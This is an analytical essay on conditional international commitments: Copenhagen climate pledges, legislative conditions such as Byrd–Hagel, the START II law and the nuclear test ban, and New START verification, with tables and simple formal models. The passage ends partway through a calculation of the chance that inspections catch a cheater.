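Negotiators had hoped for a treaty to follow the Kyoto Protocol, whose limits on developed countries' emissions ran until 2012. Instead, 29 leaders drew up a three-page Copenhagen Accord, and the full conference only "took note" of it. Developed countries had until 31 January 2010 to submit targets for 2020. According to the World Resources Institute's *From Copenhagen To Cancun*, these pledges still had no formal place in the UN climate convention ahead of the next annual conference.

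### The pledges

The table summarises some of the submissions that Raman (2010), in *Developed countries' emission cuts pledges under Copenhagen Accord*, collected.

| | Unconditional cut by 2020 | Conditional cut by 2020 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Other developed countries commit to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries "contribute adequately" |
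| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15% | Major developing economies commit to "substantially restrain emissions" and advanced economies make comparable commitments |
| Australia | | 25% | A global deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% below 1990 | A global agreement on a 2°C path, comparable efforts by developed countries, action by major developing countries that matches their capabilities, land-use rules and a broad carbon market |
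| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | A "fair and effective international framework" with ambitious targets for all major economies |
| Russia | None | 15–25% below 1990 | "Appropriate accounting" for Russia's forests and binding obligations for all major emitters |
| United States | None | About 17% below 2005 | Congress passes climate legislation, and other developed and more advanced developing countries submit pledges |

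Most of these offers were months old. According to Raman, only Russia, Croatia and Belarus, out of 39 developed countries, had raised theirs since the previous year's talks. Russia's increase is doubtful because it depends on which earlier offer is used for comparison. Raman compares the new range with an offer of 10–15%, but the European Commission's *Unlocking Europe's potential in clean innovation and growth* (2010), a draft staff paper, compares it with one of 20–25% and treats it as a retreat.

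No government named anyone else to decide whether its condition had been met, and the pledges put no numbers on words such as "comparable" and "adequately". Norway, New Zealand and Australia (for its 25% target) also required a global result that the pledges were unlikely to deliver. *Evaluation of the Copenhagen Accord* (den Elzen, Hof and colleagues, 2010) estimates that developed countries would together cut emissions to 12% below 1990 levels if they all chose their lower targets, and 18% if they all chose their higher ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change associated cuts of 25–40% with 450 parts per million, which gives roughly an even chance of staying within 2°C.

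Australia's condition for its 25% target might therefore have gone unmet even if every other country had adopted the highest target it offered. But Jotzo (2010), in *Comparing the Copenhagen emissions targets*, points out that emissions in 2020 do not determine whether the goal can be reached, because so much depends on what countries do afterwards. A government could have argued either that the deal was still "capable" of reaching the goal or that it was not, depending on whether it wanted to raise its target.

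### What governments did next

The EU had already written its 20% target into law. It never moved to 30%.

At UN talks in Bangkok in April 2011, developed countries held a workshop to explain their assumptions and discuss ways of doing more. According to *No move to close the gap at Bangkok climate talks*, by Höhne, Hare and colleagues, none raised its target, although many countries repeated that they would do more under a stronger and legally binding agreement. Only Australia put numbers on what it wanted from other countries as a group, and Höhne and colleagues thought even its numbers left room for interpretation. The United States reaffirmed its 17% target, but the administration faced legal and political obstacles to the policies needed to meet it.

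An official adviser, the Climate Change Authority, later assessed whether Australia's conditions had been met. Its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) concluded that other countries had done enough for Australia to go beyond 5%. The authority found the case for 15% unclear, because some elements of the condition had been met and others were marginal, and found that the condition for 25% had not been met. It also weighed considerations beyond the conditions, and its chair, Fraser (2014), in *Statement*, recommended a cut of at least 15%. The government said it would keep its existing target, according to the International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. In a later report, the authority reviewed newer evidence and still found that Australia had reason to go beyond 5%.

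The refusal came from a rival coalition that had won the 2013 election, not from the government that had made the pledge. But other states can rely on a conditional pledge only if it would survive a change of government.

### Measuring comparable effort

Judging whether two countries were making a comparable effort required choosing a measure. The next table compares the same targets in six ways. The first five columns are Jotzo's estimates of the percentage change in emissions by 2020, using the middle of the range where a country offered one. "Business as usual" means projected emissions without the target. The costs come from Duscha, Graichen and colleagues (2010), in *Post-2012 climate regime*, who use each country's most ambitious offer and, for these figures, assume that the country makes all its cuts at home.

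| | Since 1990 | Since 2005 | Per person, since 2005 | Per unit of GDP, since 2005 | Against business as usual | Cost in 2020, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −25 | −34 | −32 | −42 | −34 | 0.30 |
| EU | −25 | −20 | −23 | −38 | −24 | 0.22 |
| Australia | −15 | −20 | −31 | −46 | −31 | 1.23 |
| United States | −3 | −17 | −27 | −41 | −25 | 0.05 |
| Canada | 0 | −17 | −27 | −40 | −32 | 0.38 |
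| Russia | −20 | +19 | +26 | −26 | +2 | 0 |

Canada ranks last when cuts are measured from 1990, but second when they are measured by cost or by departure from business as usual. The EU ties with Japan for first when cuts are measured from 1990, but its cut per person is smaller than the American one because the US population was growing faster. Russia's emissions had collapsed between 1990 and 2005, so it could promise a 20% cut from 1990 and still emit more than it did in 2005. Jotzo observes that most developed countries, with the exceptions of Japan and Australia, had picked the base year that made their percentage cut look largest.

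Comparisons of effort by cost depend on models and on trading rules. Duscha and colleagues estimate that letting countries buy emission cuts abroad lowers Australia's cost from 1.23% of GDP to 0.41%, the EU's to 0.10% and Japan's to 0.09%. The EU's cost is then higher than Japan's, whereas without these purchases it is lower.

Business as usual is even harder to determine, since nobody can observe what would have happened without a target. This mattered most for the EU's second condition, that developing countries contribute adequately. China had promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Jotzo estimates that this would put its emissions 27% below business as usual, a slightly larger reduction than the EU's from its own baseline. Duscha and colleagues estimate 9%. For India, Jotzo estimates that the target was 7% above business as usual, while Duscha and colleagues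 estimate that it was 11% below. Part of the difficulty is that some projections assume China will fully carry out its existing energy policies, so the effort those policies take counts as business as usual.

Choosing a measure also involves a judgment about fairness. Duscha and colleagues explain that moving all countries towards equal emissions per person would require large cuts from the United States and Canada. Requiring every country to cut until the last tonne costs the same to eliminate would require the most from Russia and Ukraine, where cheap cuts remained. The World Resources Institute's *Comparability of Annex I Emission Reduction Pledges* concludes that no single method is perfect and recommends considering several.

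Analysts who combined several measures or approaches agreed more than the table might suggest. Duscha and colleagues built 12 scenarios from indicators such as income, past emission trends and the cost of cuts. They found that Norway and Switzerland had offered more than their calculated shares, the EU, Japan, Australia and New Zealand roughly their shares, and the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine less. In a separate comparison, den Elzen and colleagues also placed the United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine below the range, though they thought the American pledge might qualify if it included paying for forest protection in developing countries.

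Even so, this agreement did not give the EU a usable trigger. In its draft, the Commission judged that Japan's pledge was in line with the EU's criteria and that the American pledge fell short, because the United States was richer, had done less early on and emitted more per unit of GDP. Jotzo considered the pledges of most major countries, including the United States, broadly comparable, and suggested that the EU might need to move to 30% to remain one of the leaders. The EU's criteria gave credit for early action, which suited the EU because its emissions had fallen by about 8% between 1990 and 2005, while American emissions had risen by about 17%. The United States had not agreed to be judged by that standard, though there may be good reasons to reward early action.

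### Forests and surplus allowances

Even if states had agreed on how to measure effort, they would also have needed common rules for counting emissions. Forests absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and release it when people clear them, and the rules for counting this after 2012 were still under negotiation. Norway explained at Bangkok that forests and land use would supply six percentage points of its cut, so its 30% target meant a 24% cut in other emissions. Australia included emissions from clearing forests in its base-year total, which raised the starting point for its target. Höhne and colleagues calculated that Australia could meet its 5% target while its emissions from everything except land use and forests rose to 17–27% above 1990 levels.

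Surplus allowances raised a similar problem. The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating developed country emission allowances, which it could sell if it didn't need them. Russia and Ukraine held far more than they needed because their economies had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up. When such a country sells a spare allowance, the buyer can emit another tonne without anyone else cutting one. Russia's new target would have created more spare allowances. Duscha and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut from 1990 levels would have put Russia's limit 626 million tonnes above its projected emissions in 2020. That is about half the reduction from business as usual that the EU would have had to make to reach its 30% target.

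The estimates by den Elzen and colleagues show how the total cut by developed countries, compared with 1990, depends on what counts.

| What counts | All choose lower targets | All choose higher targets |
|---|---|---|
| No forest credits or surplus allowances | 18% | 21% |
| New surplus allowances from the 2020 targets | 12% | 18% |
| New surplus allowances and forest credits | 10% | 15% |
| New surplus allowances, forest credits and allowances left over from Kyoto | 4% | 9% |

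Moving every country from its lower to its higher target adds three to six percentage points to the total, while changing the accounting rules moves it by at least 12. A government could therefore have met its higher target under looser rules while emitting as much as its lower target allowed under stricter ones.

### When each state waits for the other

Conditional pledges faced other obstacles besides vague wording. Suppose two states use the same measure and accounts. State A promises to cut emissions by 20%, or by 30% if State B cuts by at least 15%. State B promises to cut by 5%, or by 15% if State A cuts by at least 30%.

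| A's cut | B's cut | What the pledges require |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Neither condition holds, so neither state has to move |
| 30% | 5% | B must rise to 15%, but A may return to 20% |
| 20% | 15% | A must rise to 30%, but B may return to 5% |
| 30% | 15% | Both conditions hold, so both must stay |

Both states keep their pledges in the first and last rows. They start in the first row, where each can truthfully say that its condition has not been met. Neither pledge requires a state to go first, so both may stay low even though both would prefer to be high.

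Either state could break the deadlock by moving first. If A cuts by 30%, B has to follow to keep its pledge. But if B's condition is "comparable effort" and B decides what counts, A might make the larger cut and then learn that B doesn't consider it comparable. Unclear triggers therefore make the first move riskier and the pledges harder to enforce.

### Choosing the highest consistent set

The two states could avoid the deadlock by agreeing on a rule for reading their pledges together. They would start with each state's highest offer, check every condition, and lower any target whose condition fails. They would then repeat the check until no target changes. In the example, both conditions are met at the starting targets of 30% and 15%, so those targets stand and neither state has to go first.

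Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, propose such a rule for climate policy. Each country i publishes a function c_i, which gives the action it will take for every combination of actions by the others. The rule then selects the largest set of actions in which

a_i ≤ c_i(a_−i)

for every country, where a_i is the country's own action and a_−i stands for everyone else's. In words, no country has to do more than it offered in return for what the others are doing.

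There is always a single largest set of actions that satisfies the inequality, as long as no country offers less when others do more. If two different sets satisfy it, we can combine them by giving each country the higher of its two actions. Every country then faces others who do at least as much as before, so its offer still covers what it has to do. The combined set therefore also satisfies the inequality, and each country does at least as much in it as in either original set.

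In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. A doesn't have to cut anything until others respond. Countries B, C and D then each pass a law offering to cut 8 gigatonnes if the world cuts at least 30. The largest cuts consistent with all four laws are 10, 8, 8 and 8 gigatonnes, a total of 34, and all four countries are bound as soon as the last law passes. If D never passes its law, the other three could reach only 26, so B and C don't have to cut anything. That leaves A with no cuts to match, so it has no obligation either.

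Small mismatches can cause the same damage. If state B in the earlier example asked A for 31% instead of 30%, B's condition would fail at the first check and its target would drop to 5%. A's condition would fail next, leaving both at their lower targets. Heitzig and colleagues prefer offers that rise smoothly with what others do, which would make such collapses less severe.

Their theory predicts that rational countries will settle on an outcome that no group of them could change to benefit all its members. Simulations only partly support this. In a simple game, learning algorithms did significantly better with the rule than without negotiations but fell short of the predicted outcome, and results from a larger model of the climate and the economy were mixed. Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the algorithms they had to use were too weak.

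The proposal also assumes that governments will comply with the calculated result. Each parliament would pass a law requiring its country to do so, and citizens might be able to enforce that law in court. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, but they accept that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions, as a treaty would. A country could also amend its law, and the other countries' obligations would then adjust automatically. The researchers see this as useful in a recession, but it would also let a new government lower its country's offer and thereby reduce what the others must do.

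The rule probably would not have raised the Copenhagen pledges much. It needs numbers, and "contribute adequately" doesn't supply any. The United States had no higher offer to make, and Canada had tied its target to whatever the US Congress enacted. If the US target of 17% was not comparable by the EU's criteria, the EU's 30% target would have failed at the first check.

When pledges are linked, one country's withdrawal can also lead others to weaken theirs. According to den Elzen and colleagues, global emissions in 2020 would be about 1.4 billion tonnes lower if countries chose their higher targets instead of their lower ones. But if the United States dropped its target and other countries weakened theirs in response, emissions could be as much as 2.8 billion tonnes higher.

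### Bargaining offers, excuses or sincere promises

The higher targets may have been bargaining offers. The EU described its 30% target as a "conditional offer", and a negotiator has little reason to concede such an offer without getting something in return. In the Commission's view, the United States had not met the EU's terms, so staying at 20% was consistent with the pledge. In spring 2010, after Copenhagen had failed to produce a treaty, the Commission's staff were nonetheless studying the costs and benefits of moving to 30%, which suggests that the offer was serious.

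A more cynical interpretation is that high conditional targets let governments look ambitious without having to act. Russia's pledge fits this best, since meeting it would probably have required little or no new effort. Cost estimates give this interpretation some support for other countries. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that, with limited emissions trading, the higher targets would cost developed countries an average of about 0.2% of GDP in 2020, so expense alone does not explain why so many kept their lower targets. But that estimate depends heavily on the model, and some countries, such as Australia and New Zealand, faced much higher costs.

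Governments may also have been sincere but written conditions that nobody could apply, as the disagreements over China's baseline and the American target suggest. If unclear wording had been the main obstacle, though, clearer wording should have led to higher targets. Australia put numbers on its conditions, and its own adviser later found that the case for exceeding 5% had been made, yet the target stayed at 5%. One country is weak evidence, particularly after a change of government. Still, it shows that clearer conditions are not enough when the state that made the promise also decides whether to act once they are met.

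### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

Conditional targets under the Paris Agreement mostly depend on help for developing countries, such as finance and technology, and seldom on matching cuts by other countries. Some governments had already set conditions of this kind after Copenhagen. Indonesia promised to cut emissions 26% below business as usual on its own and up to 41% with international assistance, and Mexico offered up to 30% if developed countries provided enough money and technology. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that the pledges of the seven largest developing-country emitters together amounted to a cut of about 11% below baseline without such support and 14% with it.

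A finance condition largely avoids the question of comparable effort, because the two sides contribute different things, but it can still be too vague to use. At Bangkok, the Marshall Islands dropped its demand for an international agreement and kept only its condition on finance, but had not yet worked out how much money it needed. The two sides may also wait for each other, because the recipient wants money before it builds anything and the donor wants to see results before it pays. Some donors therefore pay only for verified emission cuts.

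Heitzig and colleagues find that very few Paris pledges use conditions, and that most of those conditions are too vague to have much effect. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) examined all the pledges under the agreement and found that ambiguous ones were less ambitious than precise ones. They argue that governments promise less when they are unsure what they can deliver, because they fear the political consequences of missing a target. Low ambition could also cause the ambiguity, since a government that plans to do little has good reason to keep its pledge vague.

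## Legislatures that tie their country's commitment to a rival's

A government that sets its own condition can usually drop it. When a legislature sets the condition, the negotiator cannot waive it alone, so other countries have more reason to believe that they will get nothing unless they meet it. They may also be more confident of getting what the law promises if they do. But a condition that the negotiators cannot change may block an agreement that both governments want.

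### How tied hands help and hurt a negotiator

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of bargaining in 1988 as a two-level game. *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang 2010) explains that governments bargain with each other at one level and seek approval at home at the other. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval in a country its win-set. The countries can all ratify a treaty only if their win-sets overlap.

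A negotiator with a small win-set may gain larger concessions if she convinces the other side that her legislature would reject anything less, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a treaty would produce gains of 100 for two countries to divide, and country B's legislature will accept any share of at least 30. If country A's president is free to accept any share, A could get anywhere from 0 to 70. If A's legislature insists on at least 60, any deal must give A between 60 and 70. But if B's legislature needs at least 45, no division satisfies both legislatures, and the countries lose the whole 100 even though both governments would have accepted an even split.

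Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how much their legislatures constrain them, so the other side may dismiss a real constraint as a bluff. The two sides may then agree to a treaty that one legislature rejects, which Putnam called "involuntary defection". The risk is unusually high with the United States, where a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

### Three designs

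A legislature can refuse to let its country join until others commit, accept a restraint that lapses if others act, or promise to do more when others match it. The table groups provisions from four cases by these three designs. Russia's law on START II, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, combined two of the designs.

| Design | Provision | Trigger | Who decides whether it has been met |
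|---|---|---|---|
| No joining until others commit | US Senate's Byrd–Hagel resolution, 1997 | A climate treaty that also commits developing countries | The Senate, if the president submits the treaty |
| No joining until others commit | Russia's START II law, 2000, Article 9 | US ratification of a package of agreements signed in 1997 | Nobody needs to, because ratification is a public act |
| Restraint that lapses if others act | Russia's START II law, Article 2 | US withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences | Russia's president, after consulting parliament |
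| Restraint that lapses if others act | US nuclear testing law, 1992 | A nuclear test by any foreign state | The law names nobody |
| Increase when others match | EU emissions trading law, 2009 | A treaty requiring cuts of more than 20% by 2020 | The European Commission, then EU lawmakers |

### The Senate's condition for a climate treaty

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on a climate treaty, the US Senate voted 95–0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy.

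The resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate" and had no legal force, but the vote gave it weight. With all 100 senators present, ratification would have taken 67 votes, so at least 62 of the 95 who had voted for the resolution would have had to accept a treaty that did not meet their own terms.

The condition also contradicted the mandate for the talks. In 1995 governments had agreed, with American consent, that the new treaty would add no commitments for developing countries, and the Kyoto Protocol followed that mandate. The US delegation held out for a target at 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to be more flexible. It then accepted a target 7% below 1990 levels.

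The two-level theory does not easily explain why negotiators agreed on a treaty that the Senate had all but rejected in advance. Hovi and colleagues put three explanations to 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers. Some thought the Europeans had believed the Senate was bluffing. One German recalled the reaction as "just another resolution", and another said that most delegations had overestimated the president's power. The explanation with the most support, though also the most controversial, was that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made it look climate-friendly. Few interviewees believed that the Europeans had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States. None of the 26 came from a developing country, so the interviews reveal little about how the governments that could have met the condition saw it.

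Senator Robert Byrd later said that he had meant to strengthen the American negotiators' position, and to some extent he may have done so. One German interviewee described the resolution as a bargaining chip that the Americans used to win flexibility, and the treaty did let countries trade emission allowances, as Washington wanted. The developing countries changed their positions much less. The administration urged several of them, including China, to adopt voluntary targets, without immediate success. In November 1998 Argentina announced that it would accept a binding target, and the United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 George W. Bush rejected it, citing the 95–0 vote.

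The episode made later American promises less believable. Milkoreit (2019), in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, argues that other governments had watched the United States shape a treaty, sign it and abandon it, so they had little faith in what President Obama offered at Copenhagen. Obama assumed the Senate would remain opposed and sought an agreement with no new legal obligations, which he could join without its consent. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, China and India made pledges alongside the United States, but no country's emission target is legally binding. Milkoreit argues that American domestic politics helped produce this design. If so, the Senate's condition eventually helped bring in developing countries, although China, by then the world's largest emitter, also had its own reasons to take part.

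### Russia's conditions for START II

START II, which the US and Russian presidents signed in 1993, would have cut each side to 3,000–3,500 deployed nuclear warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's parliament did not approve it until 2000, partly because many members thought Russia had conceded too much.

Many Russian legislators came to see START II as a way to save the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences (Boese 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). In 1997 Russia and the United States had signed a package that extended the START II deadlines and clarified which defences the ABM Treaty allowed. Russia's ratification law, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, made START II's entry into force depend on American ratification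 of the whole package.

The law also listed events that would entitle, but not oblige, Russia to leave START II, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Before withdrawing, the president had to try other ways of removing the threat and consult both chambers of parliament.

Both triggers were clear, but the condition for entry into force depended on senators who disliked the ABM Treaty. Bleek's *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (2000) reports that Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had indicated that the ABM agreements would fail. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that on 26 April 2000, a week after the Russian parliament finished voting, Helms announced that his committee would consider no arms control agreement with Russia before the November elections. At that point, the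 Clinton administration had not submitted the package.

The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II. By then, the threat of Russia leaving START II no longer did much to deter the United States. Three weeks earlier, the two presidents had signed a new treaty that limited each side to fewer than 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012 and omitted START II's ban on multiple warheads. A State Department spokesman said Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its missiles. Russia also benefited, because it could keep old multiple-warhead missiles in service instead of building expensive new ones.

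Before the parliamentary vote in 2000, President Vladimir Putin had made a broader threat, that Russia would leave the whole system of arms control treaties if the United States withdrew. Instead, Russia signed the new treaty weeks before the American withdrawal took effect. It carried out the narrower threat that parliament had written into law. That threat was also easier to carry out, so the outcome doesn't show that legislation made the difference.

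### The American ban on nuclear tests

The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment of 1992 barred the United States from conducting underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The version that Senator Mark Hatfield introduced, printed in the Congressional Record, let the government spend money on a test only if the amendment allowed the test. Congress was using its control over spending, which a president cannot easily get around.

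India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the ban began, so it has lapsed by its own terms. Yet the United States had not resumed testing by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Every president up to then had continued the restraint as a voluntary policy. The ban's original wording, though no longer in effect, was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026 (*Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

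The United States had its own reasons not to test. It had already conducted 1,054 tests and could check its weapons with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service cites an analyst who argued that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up. A rival that believed this would not have been very afraid of the United States ending its ban.

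The trigger had other faults. A test by any country lifted the ban, so an Indian test freed the United States to resume testing even if Russia and China hadn't tested. The ban also didn't return if the country that had tested then stopped. The wording was also unclear about what counts as a test. The State Department has accused Russia of experiments that released some nuclear energy, which the United States regards as a breach of the zero-yield standard, but the 1992 law doesn't mention yield. And since the government planned on 24 to 36 months to prepare a test, any response would have come late.

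### Europe's clause for a 30% cut

EU lawmakers also provided for the 30% emissions cut that the EU had offered in climate talks. Article 28 of the emissions trading law, in *Provisions Applying to Aviation and Stationary Installations*, would apply once the EU signed an international agreement leading to mandatory cuts of more than 20% by 2020.

The rise to 30% would have required new legislation, so a country that met the EU's terms could count only on a report from the Commission within three months. The report had to assess whether other countries had met essentially the same two conditions as in the EU's Copenhagen offer. The Commission also had to consider whether European factories would lose business to countries with weaker rules. It would then propose legislation "as appropriate", which the European Parliament and the member governments would have to pass.

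Copenhagen produced no treaty of the required kind, and the EU kept its target at 20%. The clause showed other countries what the EU would consider, but it repeated the vague wording of the original offer. A fully automatic clause would have stated how much each country had to cut its emissions and how far the EU would then lower its own limit.

### When a condition gives a rival a reason to act

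Whether a condition can change a rival's conduct depends on what the rival would gain by meeting it. Let v be the value to the rival of the response on offer, which might be a ratified treaty, continued restraint or a larger cut. Let k be the rival's cost of meeting the condition. If p is the chance that the response comes when the rival meets the condition, and q the chance that it comes anyway, the rival has a reason to act only if

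(p − q)v > k.

Suppose the rival gains 10 if the legislature responds and loses 4 by meeting the condition. Let p be the probability that the legislature responds if the rival complies, and q the probability that it responds if the rival doesn't. If the legislature always keeps its promise and never responds otherwise, p is 1 and q is 0, and the rival gains 6 by complying. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.4, complying raises the rival's expected benefit by 3, which is less than the 4 it loses, so the rival does better by doing nothing.

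The four cases fell short in different ways:

- **Nuclear testing.** The United States held back even after others had tested, so q turned out to be close to 1. Foreign governments couldn't have known this in 1996, but they could see that Washington had little need to test.
- **The EU clause.** The Commission and the lawmakers could all decline to act, so p was well below 1 even for a country that met the terms.
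- **START II.** Russia had ratified already, so p was high, and Article 9 held q at zero. But the senators whose votes Russia needed apparently cared less about limits on Russian missiles than about freedom to build defences, so v was low and k was high.
- **Byrd–Hagel.** Developing countries would have had to give up an exemption they had already won, which made k high. They could not be sure of p either, since senators could still reject a treaty as harmful to the economy. No single country could satisfy the condition, and the resolution did not specify how many of the 129 developing countries had to commit.

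None of the provisions clearly changed the conduct it was meant to change, though Argentina's offer came closest. An American condition on START III, the planned next round of cuts, may have been more effective. The United States had refused to negotiate on START III until Russia ratified START II, and Putin mentioned the prospect of those talks when he welcomed parliament's vote. Russia wanted deeper cuts, and ratifying carried little risk if it could still block the treaty's entry into force. But Bleek attributes the vote mainly to Putin's support and a more moderate parliament.

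Of the three designs, a restraint that lapses has one clear advantage: the rival can already see it. The rival doesn't have to guess whether the legislature will deliver, only whether it would really end the restraint. However, the state that goes first has to restrain itself alone while it waits. Refusing to join until others commit avoids that problem, but it also suits legislators who want no agreement at all, because they can demand something they expect the other side to refuse. A unanimous vote can include both these legislators and colleagues who sincerely want better terms, so foreign governments may struggle to tell how many votes a concession would win.

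### Binding the next government

In the United States, refusing to join a treaty is easier to sustain than a conditional promise written into law. Thirty-four senators can block ratification indefinitely, which is why a resolution with no legal force could matter for two decades. But a later majority can repeal a law that commits the country to act, and presidents may also have ways around it. According to the government's plan for managing its nuclear weapons, the president could declare a national emergency and waive legal restrictions that stood in the way of a test.

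Governments sometimes make international commitments because they expect to lose power. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model governments that want their successors to protect the environment but would rather not pay for it themselves. A treaty lets today's government bind the next one. Harstad and Kessler cite evidence that world trade rules helped the US government make trade policy commitments it could not otherwise have made.

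In their model, the number of countries m that will join a demanding and fully enforced treaty is limited by

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/s²).

Here β is 1 if a government expects its successors to make the choices it would want, and it is lower when power changes hands often and the parties disagree sharply. The spillover s is the harm a unit of pollution does in each other country, divided by the harm it does at home. At most three countries join when β is 1, but ten can when β is 0.5 and s is 0.1.

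That gain disappears when pollution harms every other country as much as the one that emits it (s = 1), as the model assumes for climate change. The limit then stays at three however low β is. The wish to bind a successor therefore helps mainly where a country's restraint benefits the country itself, and does little where the benefits go mostly to rivals unless the treaty asks for less.

The effect on compliance can also be positive or negative. A government that worries about its successors has more to lose if the treaty collapses, but it will still break the treaty if it gives too little weight to the future, as in the two-state model.

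Other motives are less reassuring to a foreign government. *Shaming Paris* (Melnick and Smith 2025) analyzes a case in which the party in power sets a climate target, voters choose between a greener and a less green party, and the winner decides how hard to try. Other countries then shame leaders who seem to have fallen short. The greener party may set a high target to pressure its opponents to do more if they win. But the less green party may also set a high target that it does not intend to meet, because the greener party would feel obliged to meet it and voters would dislike the cost.

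Melnick and Smith give the example of Britain, where Boris Johnson's Conservative government promised in December 2020 to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, delayed the ban on selling new petrol cars and the phase-out of gas boilers, so the policies behind the pledge changed while the same party was still in power.

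## Verifying that the other side has performed

The bank in an assurance contract counts the money it has received to check whether the condition has been met. Governments that promise restraint seldom have a neutral party to do this, so each usually checks the other. The process has five steps, and a violator can gain time at each one. Each side first declares what it has, as a baseline. Each then observes the other, using satellites or inspectors. When an observation doesn't fit the declaration, they try to explain the difference. Each then decides whether the other has complied and, finally, how to respond.

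New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, included all five steps. It came into force in February 2011 and gave the two countries seven years to meet three limits. The table compares those limits with the totals each side declared, as collected by Topychkanov in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*.

| | Limit | Russia, Feb 2011 | Russia, Sept 2020 | US, Feb 2011 | US, Sept 2020 |
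|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,447 | 1,800 | 1,457 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 510 | 882 | 675 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 865 | 764 | 1,124 | 800 |

The third limit kept either side from holding a large stock of spare launchers that it could quickly load. Russia already met the first two limits the day the treaty took effect, so the United States had to make most of the cuts.

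### From declaration to response

Each side had to update its declaration within 30 days of the end of every six-month period, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). A change made just after a period began could go unreported in these updates for about seven months. The two sides therefore also notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and had exchanged 21,293 notifications by December 2020. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so the United States knew when to look for it by satellite, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, so a missile missing from the database would have been evidence of cheating.

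Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so each side could also make ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false figure might be exposed. Each side could make eight more inspections a year at sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

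The two countries had carried out 252 inspections by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association. This was the combined maximum the treaty allowed them over seven years.

An earlier treaty, START I, allowed 28 inspections a year, while New START allowed 18. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the smaller quota by pointing out that START I's inspections had to cover 70 sites in four countries, whereas New START's covered 35 sites in Russia. It quoted Admiral Mullen's claim that New START provided almost twice as many inspections per facility. Dividing inspections by sites gives an increase of only about a quarter, from 0.40 per site to 0.51. Mullen's claim is right if each of New START's ten visits to deployed weapons counts as two, because one such visit gathered the information that had taken two under START I.

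The treaty set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission to discuss disputes, but no body to rule on them. The commission had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. In 2018 Russia objected to the way the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers so that they would no longer count toward the treaty's limits. In 2020 it was still claiming that the United States was 101 over the limit on launchers and bombers. Both countries continued with the treaty anyway. Other questions progressed faster. After American enquiries about new Russian weapons, Russia's foreign minister confirmed in April 2020 that the treaty could cover two of them.

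Each government judged the other's compliance for itself. The US State Department reports to the Senate by the end of January on the previous year, so more than twelve months can pass between a violation and the annual finding on it. Officials may know about the violation and complain much earlier.

A response can take even longer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarine missiles would take many months because each submarine has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. For a state that plans to answer cheating by building up its own forces, the detection lag includes this time as well as the time its inspectors need.

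### The chance of catching a cheater

Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, and inspectors pick one missile at random on each visit. Each visit then has a chance p of 20% of exposing the violation. The chance that n visits all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

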